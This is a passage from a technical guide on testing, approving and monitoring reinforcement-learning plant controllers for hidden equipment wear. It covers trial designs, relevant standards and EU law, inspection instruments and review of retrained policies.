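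The weights become useless over long periods. Suppose the new policy always makes the same choice in a given situation, and the old controller made that choice 90% of the time. With five-minute steps, about 28% of recorded hours match the new policy throughout, but only about one day in 15 trillion does. If the old controller never took a particular action in some situation, π_old is zero for that action and no weighting can help. This is common, because most conventional controllers respond to a given situation in only one way.

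Other methods fit a model of the plant to the records, or learn the expected total reward directly, as Zhan and colleagues did for data-centre cooling. Both can give an answer for conditions the old controller avoided, but only by extrapolating. Hein and colleagues warn that when records come from a safe old policy, "large parts of the state space" are missing. Some research tests avoid the problem by generating records with random actions, which few plants would allow.

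When damage is hidden, the records also do not contain the quantity to be estimated. An engineer can apply a damage law to the recorded temperatures, but needs evidence that the law is correct. If the old controller ran at 40 °C on hot afternoons, but never for more than an hour at a time, the records do not show what a second consecutive hour does. Deposits that take several hours to form at that temperature would never have appeared.

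A table of operating hours is often more useful than an elaborate estimate. The engineer divides operation into bands of temperature, load and other causes of damage, then counts the hours in each band under the old controller and under the new one in simulation. The old records contain almost no information about wear in a band where the old controller spent only a day a year, which matters if the new one would spend a month there.

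### Real hardware and advisory mode

A hardware-in-the-loop test connects the plant's real control equipment to a simulated plant. Engineers can cut the network, freeze a sensor reading or send a value in the wrong units, then check that control returns safely to the old system. CISA suggests virtual controllers for faster testing when physical effects don't matter.

These tests can also reveal a source of wear that a simulator missed. Suppose a policy corrects the whole error at each step, but the real equipment adds a delay of one step. The reading then swings above and below its target indefinitely, repeating every six steps. With five-minute steps, that makes 48 swings a day, or about 17,500 a year. Small swings break no limit. Connecting a real valve on a test bench would show how much of this movement reaches the mechanism.

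In advisory mode, operators may notice problems that nobody wrote into the limits. But the equipment then runs on a mixture of the policy's choices and theirs. If operators reject only the 2% of recommendations that would run the plant hottest, the plant never runs that hot during the trial. In closed loop, the same policy would run it that hot for about 175 hours a year. The team should record the reason for each rejection and turn those reasons into limits before closed loop begins.

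A policy that acts every minute makes 1,440 recommendations a day, more than anyone can consider properly. If operators look at only one every 15 minutes, they are testing a slower controller than the one that will take over.

### Closed loop, first narrow and then wider

A sensible first closed-loop trial keeps the policy within the range where the old controller usually ran, because existing inspections of the plant provide some evidence about wear there. CISA advises caution with AI that directly controls equipment, because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and recommends setting thresholds for returning to conventional control. Google's two layers of checks serve a similar purpose.

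The thresholds usually concern performance and safety. An operator can add others for damage, such as the number of starts in a week or the hours above a given temperature. Fallback can cause wear if each handover restarts a machine, and a policy that regains control automatically may trigger the same fallback again an hour later. A minimum wait before the policy regains control prevents this. Operators also need to keep practising manual control, since CISA warns that reliance on AI can erode the skill.

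A controller's success within a narrow temperature range does not justify giving it a wider one. The old controller ran at 30 °C for 23 hours a day and at 40 °C for one, with a damage rate that doubles every 10 °C. If the new policy may go no higher than 32 °C, the worst it can do is hold that temperature all day, which causes 10% more damage than the old controller did. With a limit of 35 °C, the worst case is 36% more damage, and with a limit of 40 °C it is 92% more. Whoever approves each increase in the limit should see this calculation and decide whether the next inspection needs to come sooner.

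A retrained controller also needs new tests. Gu trained each RL algorithm 50 times with the same reward, and for two of the three algorithms, some runs produced good policies and others failed, purely because of randomness in training. Approval should therefore apply to one trained policy, and a retrained version should at least repeat the simulator and replay tests before it replaces the old one.

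### What standards and laws require

The main rules deal thoroughly with sudden hazards and much less with gradual damage.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Treatment of slow damage |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 | In use | Regular tests find deterioration in protective devices, not in the whole plant |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published guidance | Discusses models that go out of date; ties safety functions to specific events |
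| ISO/IEC TS 22440, its successor | Draft | Too early to tell |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Due to apply from 20 January 2027 | Requires machine makers to allow for fatigue, ageing, corrosion and abrasion |
| EU AI Act | In force, with high-risk duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Relevant mainly if the controller counts as high-risk |
| CISA's guidance | Voluntary | Concentrates on failures, security and model drift |

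IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, the protection that depends on equipment such as interlocks working correctly. IEC 61511 applies the same ideas to process plants. Under both, the engineer assumes that an ordinary controller will sometimes fail and provides independent protection, so the controller does not have to be safe on its own. Unless the controller meets the requirements for a safety system, the engineer cannot assume a rate of dangerous failures lower than one per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

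A learned controller can invalidate the safety analysis without failing. Suppose an interlock fails to act once in every 100 times it is needed. If it is needed once in 11 years, the accident it should prevent happens about once in 1,100 years. A policy that runs close to the trip point and needs the interlock ten times as often shortens that interval to about 110 years. The safety analysis then has to be redone, even though the interlock is unchanged.

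IEC 61508 defines harm to include damage to property, which can include corrosion. But a safety function has to keep the equipment safe "in respect of a specific hazardous event", such as a pipe bursting, and the years of thinning that lead to the burst don't count as one. The standards do require periodic tests of protective devices. If a policy makes deposits block a pressure sensor's connecting tube twice as fast, the plant needs to test that sensor about twice as often to keep the same protection.

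TR 5469 classifies AI by how it is used. Levels A and B cover AI inside a safety system or in its development. Level C covers AI outside the safety system that can still affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the safety system has to act. Level D covers AI separated well enough to have no effect on the safety system. A plant controller will usually be C or D. The report allows learning during operation only at level D, and it offers no acceptable way to use level C technology that is too opaque for any known method to establish the necessary properties. A supplier therefore has a reason to claim level D, and the approver should ask for the expected number of interlock trips before accepting the claim.

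The report also warns about reward hacking and random exploration on live processes. Its advice on long-term change covers drift in input data and models but not equipment wear. It suggests using incident statistics as continuing evidence of safety, which works poorly for hidden damage because there may be no incident until the part fails.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements. Part 1 of its successor will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional-safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. The entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which covers examples, shows that voting on a committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. No final version appears to be out yet.

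In July 2026 the EU changed both of its relevant laws through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the new dates in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), duties for stand-alone high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products as a safety component start on 2 August 2028. These duties include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and evidence of robustness.

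Many plant controllers will fall outside the rules for high-risk AI. AI that only optimises performance is not automatically high-risk if its failure or malfunction poses no risk to health or safety. This test addresses breakdowns, but a policy can corrode a vessel while working as its designers trained it to. An approver should therefore also consider what years of normal operation could do. AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity can count as high-risk in its own right, so a policy that runs a district-heating plant needs a careful legal check.

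The Machinery Regulation comes closest to addressing hidden damage. It requires that materials withstand fatigue, ageing, corrosion and abrasion in the intended use, and that instructions cover the inspections needed for safety. These duties fall on the machine's maker, who may not have expected an RL controller to start the machine 20 times a day. Someone who changes a machine's software after sale can also become legally responsible as its manufacturer if the change increases a risk enough to require new protective measures. Extra fatigue could conceivably increase a risk that much.

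The regulation's detailed rules on AI are still to come. According to *Digital Omnibus AI*, a summary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, the Commission must transfer the relevant AI Act requirements into machinery law in time for 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French workplace safety body, says that until then manufacturers may use suitable standards written for the AI Act. It adds that much will depend on how well the new rules fit real machines.

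CISA's voluntary guidance is the most practical of these documents for an operator. It recommends logging the AI's inputs and outputs, adding its possible failures to existing safety procedures, and agreeing with the vendor on when the operator can switch off AI features. It notes that most international AI standards suit office computing better than plant control. An operator could use the same logs to calculate damage if the logs also record the action the equipment finally received.

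### Questions for the supplier

A reviewer can put the following questions to a supplier before allowing closed-loop operation.

| Question | What a useful answer contains |
|---|---|
| Which trained version did you test? | A fixed version number, and the tests you repeat after retraining |
| Which kinds of damage did the tests calculate? | A damage law for each, its source and its range of error |
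| Did a deliberately harmful policy fail the tests? | The policy used and the test that caught it |
| What happened with worn equipment, biased sensors and unfavourable parameters together? | The worst yearly damage, not just the average |
| Where will the policy run that the old controller seldom did? | Hours a year in each operating band, old and new |
| How far and how often will the equipment move? | Yearly starts, valve travel and reversals, set against the maker's ratings |
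| What did operators reject in advisory mode? | The reasons, and the limits added because of them |
| What is the worst the policy may do until the next inspection? | Total damage from holding the worst permitted action throughout |
| How often will the interlocks have to act? | An estimate compared with the plant's existing safety analysis |
| What triggers fallback, and what does a handover do to the equipment? | Thresholds, waiting times and the number of restarts |
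| Who tells the inspectors when operation changes? | A named person and an agreed trigger for a new inspection date |

Few suppliers will be able to answer everything. If the damage laws are missing or weak, the policy can still take over within the range the old controller used, as long as it doesn't cause more frequent equipment starts and movements than the old controller did. If the supplier cannot explain the fallback or estimate the number of interlock trips, the policy should stay in advisory mode.

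## Measuring damage during trials and in service

The alternating-day chiller trials of Luo and colleagues could compare the controllers' energy use but not their wear, because both ran the same machines. If the old controller does d_old of damage a day and the new one d_new, an inspection after N days finds

D = D(0) + (N/2) × (d_old + d_new)

The inspection measures only the total damage from both controllers. If each controller ran for 50 of the 100 days and the inspection finds 100 units of new damage, both may have caused one unit per day of use, or the new one may have caused 1.5 and the old one 0.5.

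Counting failures under each controller doesn't help either. A bearing that the new controller has worn out may fail on any day, so about half of such failures will happen while the old controller is running. The two controllers would have similar failure counts even if the new one caused all the extra wear.

Statisticians call this kind of trial a switchback experiment. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) lists the carryover effect, in which earlier treatments affect later results, as a main challenge of the method. The usual remedy is to discard the data just after each switch, as the chiller researchers did with two hours of readings. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) finds that this considerably improves the estimates, but in a model where carryover fades with time. Water temperatures settle within hours, but bearing wear is permanent, so discarding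 data cannot remove its effect on later results.

### Trial designs that separate the wear

The simplest solution is to give each controller its own equipment. An engineer pairs machines of the same model, age and duty, then tosses a coin to decide which machine in each pair gets the new policy. Without the coin toss, people may give the policy the newest machine. The two machines should not share a load, because the policy could reduce the damage to its own machine by leaving more work to the other.

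An operator with several sites can introduce the policy at one site after another, in random order. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. *The stepped wedge trial design* (Brown and Lilford, 2006) reviewed 12 studies that used the design or planned to. It suits an operator who intends to install the policy everywhere anyway. It gives better evidence in that situation than most non-randomised evaluations, according to *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial*. The analysis has to allow for changes over time that affect every site, such as a hot summer.

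*Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* points out that staggering can also show how an effect develops over time. This is useful for slow damage, but only if the rollout is slow too. If six plants switch at two-month intervals, all of them have the new policy after a year, and damage that takes 14 months to appear will show up when no plant is left on the old controller for comparison. The operator should leave longer gaps or keep one or two plants on the old controller.

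A plant with only one machine has to rely on at least three inspections: one well before the handover to the new controller, one at the handover and one afterwards. The first two give the wear rate before the handover, and the last two give the rate under the new controller. A change in the weather, the water or the product could still explain a difference between the two rates.

Fouling is an exception because cleaning removes it. The operator can run one controller between two cleanings, run the other until the next cleaning, and compare the deposits each leaves. The second controller then starts without the first one's deposits, which discarding two hours could not ensure.

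### How many machines a trial needs

Failures are rare, so a trial that counts them needs a very large number of machines. If p₁ is the share of machines that fail under the old controller and p₂ the share under the new one, the number needed in each group is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, z₂ is 0.84. With p₁ at 2% and p₂ at 2.5%, n is about 13,800.

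| Annual failure rate, old and new | Length of trial | When the extra failures begin | Machines per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 4% | 1 year | At once | 1,140 |
| 2% and 2.5% | 1 year | At once | 13,800 |
| 2% and 2.5% | 2,000 hours | At once | 61,500 |
| 2% and 2.5% | 1 year | After 6 months | 52,200 |
| 2% and 2.5% | 1 year | After 9 months | 203,000 |
| 2% and 2.5% | 1 year | After a year or more | No number is enough |

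Whether a trial lasts one year or 2,000 hours, the length of the tests in the Chinese data centre, it needs roughly 280 failures in one group and 350 in the other. The shorter trial therefore needs over four times as many machines.

A delay before failures appear weakens a trial more than a short duration does. If the extra failures begin after six months, only half of them fall within the year, and p₂ drops from 2.5% to 2.25%. This halves the difference between the two failure rates, which nearly quadruples the number of machines needed. The delay was even longer at Microsoft's HH1 site, where disk failures rose only in the second summer.

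A longer trial can recover most of the loss. If the delay is a year, the team can follow the machines for two years and compare the groups only in the second year. This again requires about 13,800 working machines per group at the start of that year. The team must choose the comparison period in advance, because searching the results for the worst few months will turn up differences due to chance.

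The formula assumes that machines fail independently, but machines in one building share air, water and a controller. If each building holds m machines and the correlation between their failures is ρ, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. With 1,000 machines per building, a correlation of 0.001 nearly doubles it. Higgins, Eldridge and Li say in *Including variants on randomized trials*, a chapter of a handbook for medical reviewers, that trials which assign whole groups need analysis methods suited to that design.

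The team also has to agree on what counts as a failure. Manousakis and colleagues counted each component as failed only once, at the first reported fault that needed a technician. Without such a rule, the team could count repeated faults in one machine as several failures.

Very few operators have enough equipment to judge a policy by counting failures. At a site with ten chillers and a 2% annual failure rate, the chance of a year without failures is 82%. If a new policy doubles the failure rate, the chance is still 66%. A first year without failures is therefore almost no evidence that the policy is harmless.

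Measuring wear requires far fewer machines. If wear rates among similar machines vary with a standard deviation of 20%, and inspectors can measure wear with little error, about 12 matched pairs are enough to detect a 25% rise in the wear rate with the same power. A 25% rise in wear may not cause 25% more failures, but detecting it warns the operator while there is still time to act.

### Instruments that find damage before failure

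The table compares five ways to detect damage in running equipment. Batteries need the separate diagnostics described earlier.

| Method | What it detects | How soon | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrosion coupons | Average metal loss in the water | 30 to 90 days | Cracks, and corrosion in places unlike the test rack |
| Fixed ultrasonic sensors | Thinning of the wall beneath the sensor | Days to weeks | Thinning anywhere else |
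| Vibration analysis | Defects in gears and bearings | Once a defect changes the vibration | Early wear and some serious damage |
| Oil analysis | Metal particles from worn parts | At the next sample, sometimes long before failure | Particles outside the method's size range |
| Heat-transfer trends | Deposits in heat exchangers | Usually months | Thin deposits, and corrosion that leaves heat transfer unchanged |

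**Corrosion coupons.** A coupon is a small piece of metal that technicians weigh, leave in the water and weigh again. *UFC 3-240-13FN* (2005), a now-cancelled US military manual, rates the results of 90-day tests in cooling water. For mild steel pipes, it rates a loss of less than about 0.025 mm a year as excellent and more than 0.25 mm as unacceptable. At the lower rate, a steel coupon with a surface of 20 cm² loses about 0.1 g in 90 days, which a laboratory balance can easily measure.

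Weight loss is a poor guide to pitting, in which corrosion makes small holes. A pit 1 mm wide and 1 mm deep could pierce a thin-walled exchanger tube but removes only about 6 mg of steel. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Laboratory Immersion Corrosion Testing of Metals* does not cover the specific evaluation of localised attack. Under the military manual, inspectors look for pits by eye, and any pitting is unacceptable.

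Corrosion coupons must be exposed for the same length of time under both controllers. AWT's *Standards for Corrosion Rates* (2024) explains that coupons left in for 30 days or less usually show higher corrosion rates than those left in for 90 days, because fresh metal is more active. A team that used 90-day coupons before the handover and 30-day coupons after it could blame the policy for a rise caused by the shorter test. *UFC 3-240-13FN* recommends placing coupons in both the cold supply and the hot return water, or in the return if there is only one rack. A single rack in the supply could miss corrosion caused by a policy that makes the return water hotter.

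Ultrasonic gauges measure the thickness of a metal wall by timing an echo from its far side. Gajdacsi (2015), in *High Accuracy Ultrasonic Degradation Monitoring*, says that manual readings can vary by as much as ±1 mm, mainly because inspectors do not place the probe in the same spot each time. Permanently attached sensors avoid this error and can detect corrosion of 0.1 mm a year within a few days.

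For a vessel like the one in the chemical-plant example, which has 2 mm of wall to lose and corrodes at 0.125 mm a year, measurement error can determine whether faster corrosion is detected in time. Suppose a new policy doubles the rate. If each manual reading has a typical error of 0.5 mm, the extra loss takes more than 11 years to reach twice the error in the difference between two readings, but the wall would reach its minimum thickness after eight. Careful readings at marked points, with a typical error of 0.05 mm, would shorten the detection time to about 14 months.

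In the laboratory, fixed sensors have been precise enough to follow corrosion almost daily. Zou (2017), in *High Accuracy Ultrasonic Corrosion Monitoring*, achieved a repeatability of 40 nanometres. A wall corroding at 0.1 mm a year loses about 270 nanometres a day, so such a sensor might distinguish the damage done under each of two controllers that alternate daily, provided the corrosion rate responds at once to each change of controller. This precision is harder to achieve in field conditions. In Gajdacsi's corrosion experiments, where the temperature varied by about 4 °C, the smallest loss the sensor could reliably detect was 1,000 nanometres, or nearly four days' corrosion at 0.1 mm a year.

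Temperature changes caused by the new policy are a particular problem because they distort thickness readings. Sound travels roughly 1% slower in steel for every 55 °C of warming, so if a 10 mm wall runs 5 °C hotter, an uncorrected sensor would show about 0.009 mm too much metal. This would hide a month of corrosion at 0.1 mm a year. The sensor therefore needs a thermometer beside it so that its readings can be corrected.

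Corrosion also roughens the inside of the wall, which distorts the echo. In Gajdacsi's simulations of random, even corrosion, an improved method of analysing the echo gave corrosion rates between about 25% below and 10% above the true rate in 90% of cases. That is accurate enough to detect a doubling of the rate but not a 10% rise. Using several sensors reduced the errors to about 30% of those from a single sensor.

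*Observation of flow dependent corrosion rate by ultrasound corrosion monitoring* describes a field trial in which ultrasound sensors on a gas pipeline detected a significant rise in corrosion within three weeks, in a period when the flow had doubled. A policy that changes flow rates could cause a similar rise, though the sensors would detect it only where they were fitted.

**Vibration.** Worn gears and bearings vibrate at characteristic frequencies, but experts often fail to find the damage. In *Wind Turbine Gearbox Condition Monitoring Round Robin Study*, Sheng (2012) describes a test in which 16 teams from universities and companies analysed the vibration of a wind-turbine gearbox that had twice lost its oil, without knowing what was wrong with it. Technicians then took the gearbox apart and found 12 damaged items. The teams agreed that vibration analysis should be able to detect seven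 of them, but the best team found only five, and most teams missed more damage than they falsely reported. To avoid destroying the gearbox, the test ran at no more than half the rated power, which may have made the damage harder to find.

Vibration changes with speed and load as well as with damage, so a policy that runs a pump faster can change the readings even if the pump is undamaged. Operators can avoid mistaking this change for damage by running the pump at the same speed and load for a few minutes each month and comparing only those readings.

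In *Correlative Method for Diagnosing Gas-Turbine Tribological Systems*, Deliś, Kłysz and Przysowa (2023) studied 1,250 oil samples from 29 aircraft engines over five years. They measured the metals in each sample with a spectrometer and set limits for iron that depended on its aluminium and zinc content. In one engine, iron above these limits indicated accelerated wear long before critical damage.

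The spectrometer works only for particles up to about 8 to 10 micrometres across. According to *On the Investigation of Frequency Characteristics of a Novel Inductive Debris Sensor*, normal wear produces particles of 1 to 20 micrometres and abnormal wear produces particles of 50 to 100. The spectrometer could therefore miss the particles from abnormal wear. Magnetic plugs and sensors in the oil line catch larger particles, but most in-line sensors cannot identify the metal or detect fine debris, so an operator needs the spectrometer as well.

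Fresh oil dilutes the iron that wear leaves in a machine's oil. The engines in the study hold 11 litres and use about 0.1 litres an hour, so about every 110 hours they take in as much new oil as they hold. If a policy makes a machine use more oil, the iron concentration can stay level while wear increases. The operator should therefore record every top-up and calculate the metal worn away per running hour.

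**Heat transfer.** An engineer can follow fouling with routine sensors by calculating the heat-transfer coefficient:

U = Q / (A × ΔT)

Q is the heat flow, A is the surface area and ΔT is the average temperature difference between the two fluids. Deposits lower U. Published detection limits are hard to find, but they can be roughly estimated from sensor errors. Suppose the water changes temperature by 5 °C in the exchanger, ΔT is 4 °C, the temperature readings can drift by 0.1 °C and the flow meter can drift by 2%. The combined error in U is then about 4%, so a fall of less than 8% or 9% could be due to the sensors alone.

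The policy can also change U. The heat transfer coefficient of flowing water varies with roughly the 0.8th power of its speed, so cutting the flow by 10% lowers that coefficient by about 8%, even in a clean exchanger. A fair comparison uses hours with the same flow and load under both controllers.

### What operators have published

Few operators, if any, have published measurements of equipment condition under a learned controller. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* finds that field applications of RL are rare in the areas it covers, including building control, and that few are adequately documented. The studies from 2025 and 2026 closest to this subject use models or existing datasets. For example, the pumped-storage study by Kwon and colleagues calculates a wear index for a simulated machine.

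*A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) trains a policy to set a nuclear reactor's power and schedule its maintenance, using a simplified model that gives the pumps' wear rate each hour. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Process Framework for Operating Condition Optimization* (2025) estimates an engine's condition from its sensors. When the estimate reaches the worst of three states, the policy triggers maintenance, which returns the engine to the best state. The paper tests this on NASA's turbofan dataset, which is simulated, and on bearing data.

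Better use of maintenance records may help operators who replace parts before they fail. Yan, Sarabi and colleagues (2026), in *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction*, train a model to make the expected remaining life now equal one time step plus the expected remaining life at the next step. The model can therefore learn from short fragments of a machine's history, even if they end before the machine fails. On simulated and NASA data, this gave better predictions than a conventional method when few complete histories were available. However, the method does not account for the controller's actions. A model trained on records from the old controller would predict how long a part lasts under that controller, and could be too optimistic under a new one.

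### Monitoring after the handover

Measurement should start before the policy takes control, so that the operator can compare damage under the new controller with damage before the handover. Fitting sensors and coupons a year ahead gives a baseline that covers every season.

Ordinary logs give the earliest warning. Each week, the operator can add up the hours the equipment spent near each limit and compare them with the old controller's hours in similar weather. In the earlier 40 °C example, one week of logs would show 168 hours near the limit under the new controller, compared with seven under the old one.

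The running damage total is calculated from the same logs, using the actions the equipment actually received. An early inspection then checks the damage law used to calculate that total. The inspection has to be late enough for the extra damage to exceed the measurement error and early enough to leave a safe margin. With careful readings of the vessel above, a policy that tripled the corrosion rate would be detectable after about seven months, years before the wall reached its minimum thickness. An inspection at 14 months would also reveal a doubled rate.

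The operator should decide in advance what will happen when a measurement looks bad. The values below are starting points that each plant would need to adapt.

| Measurement | Investigate | Return to the old controller |
|---|---|---|
| Hours near a limit | Twice the old controller's in similar weather | At this pace, the damage budget will run out before the next inspection |
| Estimated damage so far | 10% ahead of plan | The total will exceed the budget even with gentler operation |
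| Metal in oil, or vibration at a fixed speed and load | 3 standard deviations above the baseline | 4 standard deviations, confirmed by a second reading |
| Wall-thinning rate | Above the rate in the inspection plan | The wall would reach its minimum before the next inspection |
| Gap in the damage records | One day | Long enough for the worst permitted operation to use up the remaining margin |

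The limits of three and four standard deviations are the traditional warning and alarm levels in oil analysis, according to Deliś and colleagues. They also keep false alarms manageable. If an operator checks 20 independent, normally distributed measurements every week, one will exceed three standard deviations by chance about 1.4 times a year, but four only about once in 30 years.

Returning to the old controller stops the policy from adding damage but does not repair what is already there, and a crack may keep growing under normal loads. The damage may also have another cause, such as a bad batch of water-treatment chemicals. If a similar machine has stayed on the old controller, the operator can check whether it shows the same trend.

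### Reviewing retrained policies

A policy that keeps learning makes it harder to connect damage with its cause. Luo and colleagues retrained their prediction model every day, and during the three months of trials people also made several changes to the software that passed the policy's commands to the equipment. Dozens of versions therefore contributed to the wear. An inspection afterwards would measure only the total, as it does when two controllers alternate. Operators should record the version number with every action. Where the damage could be serious, they should keep one version for a whole inspection interval.

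Each retraining is a change to the plant and needs a review, but a committee can't meet every day, so software can do the routine part. Luo and colleagues built a set of automatic tests after they found that their models often predicted energy use from the plant's state alone, regardless of the proposed action. One test had the models predict how energy use would change if the chillers' temperature setpoint moved by about 0.3 °C, then compared the prediction with what engineers expected.

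An operator can add similar tests for damage. The software runs each new version through the same simulated weeks and calculates its starts, valve movement, hours near each limit and total damage. The new version can take over if every figure stays within the range the reviewers approved. Otherwise, the previous version keeps running until an engineer and an inspector have looked at the change.

Each retrained controller's damage rate must be compared with that of the version people originally approved, rather than the previous day's version. If each daily retraining raised the damage rate by 1%, no single increase would look alarming, but after 90 days the rate would be nearly two and a half times the original.
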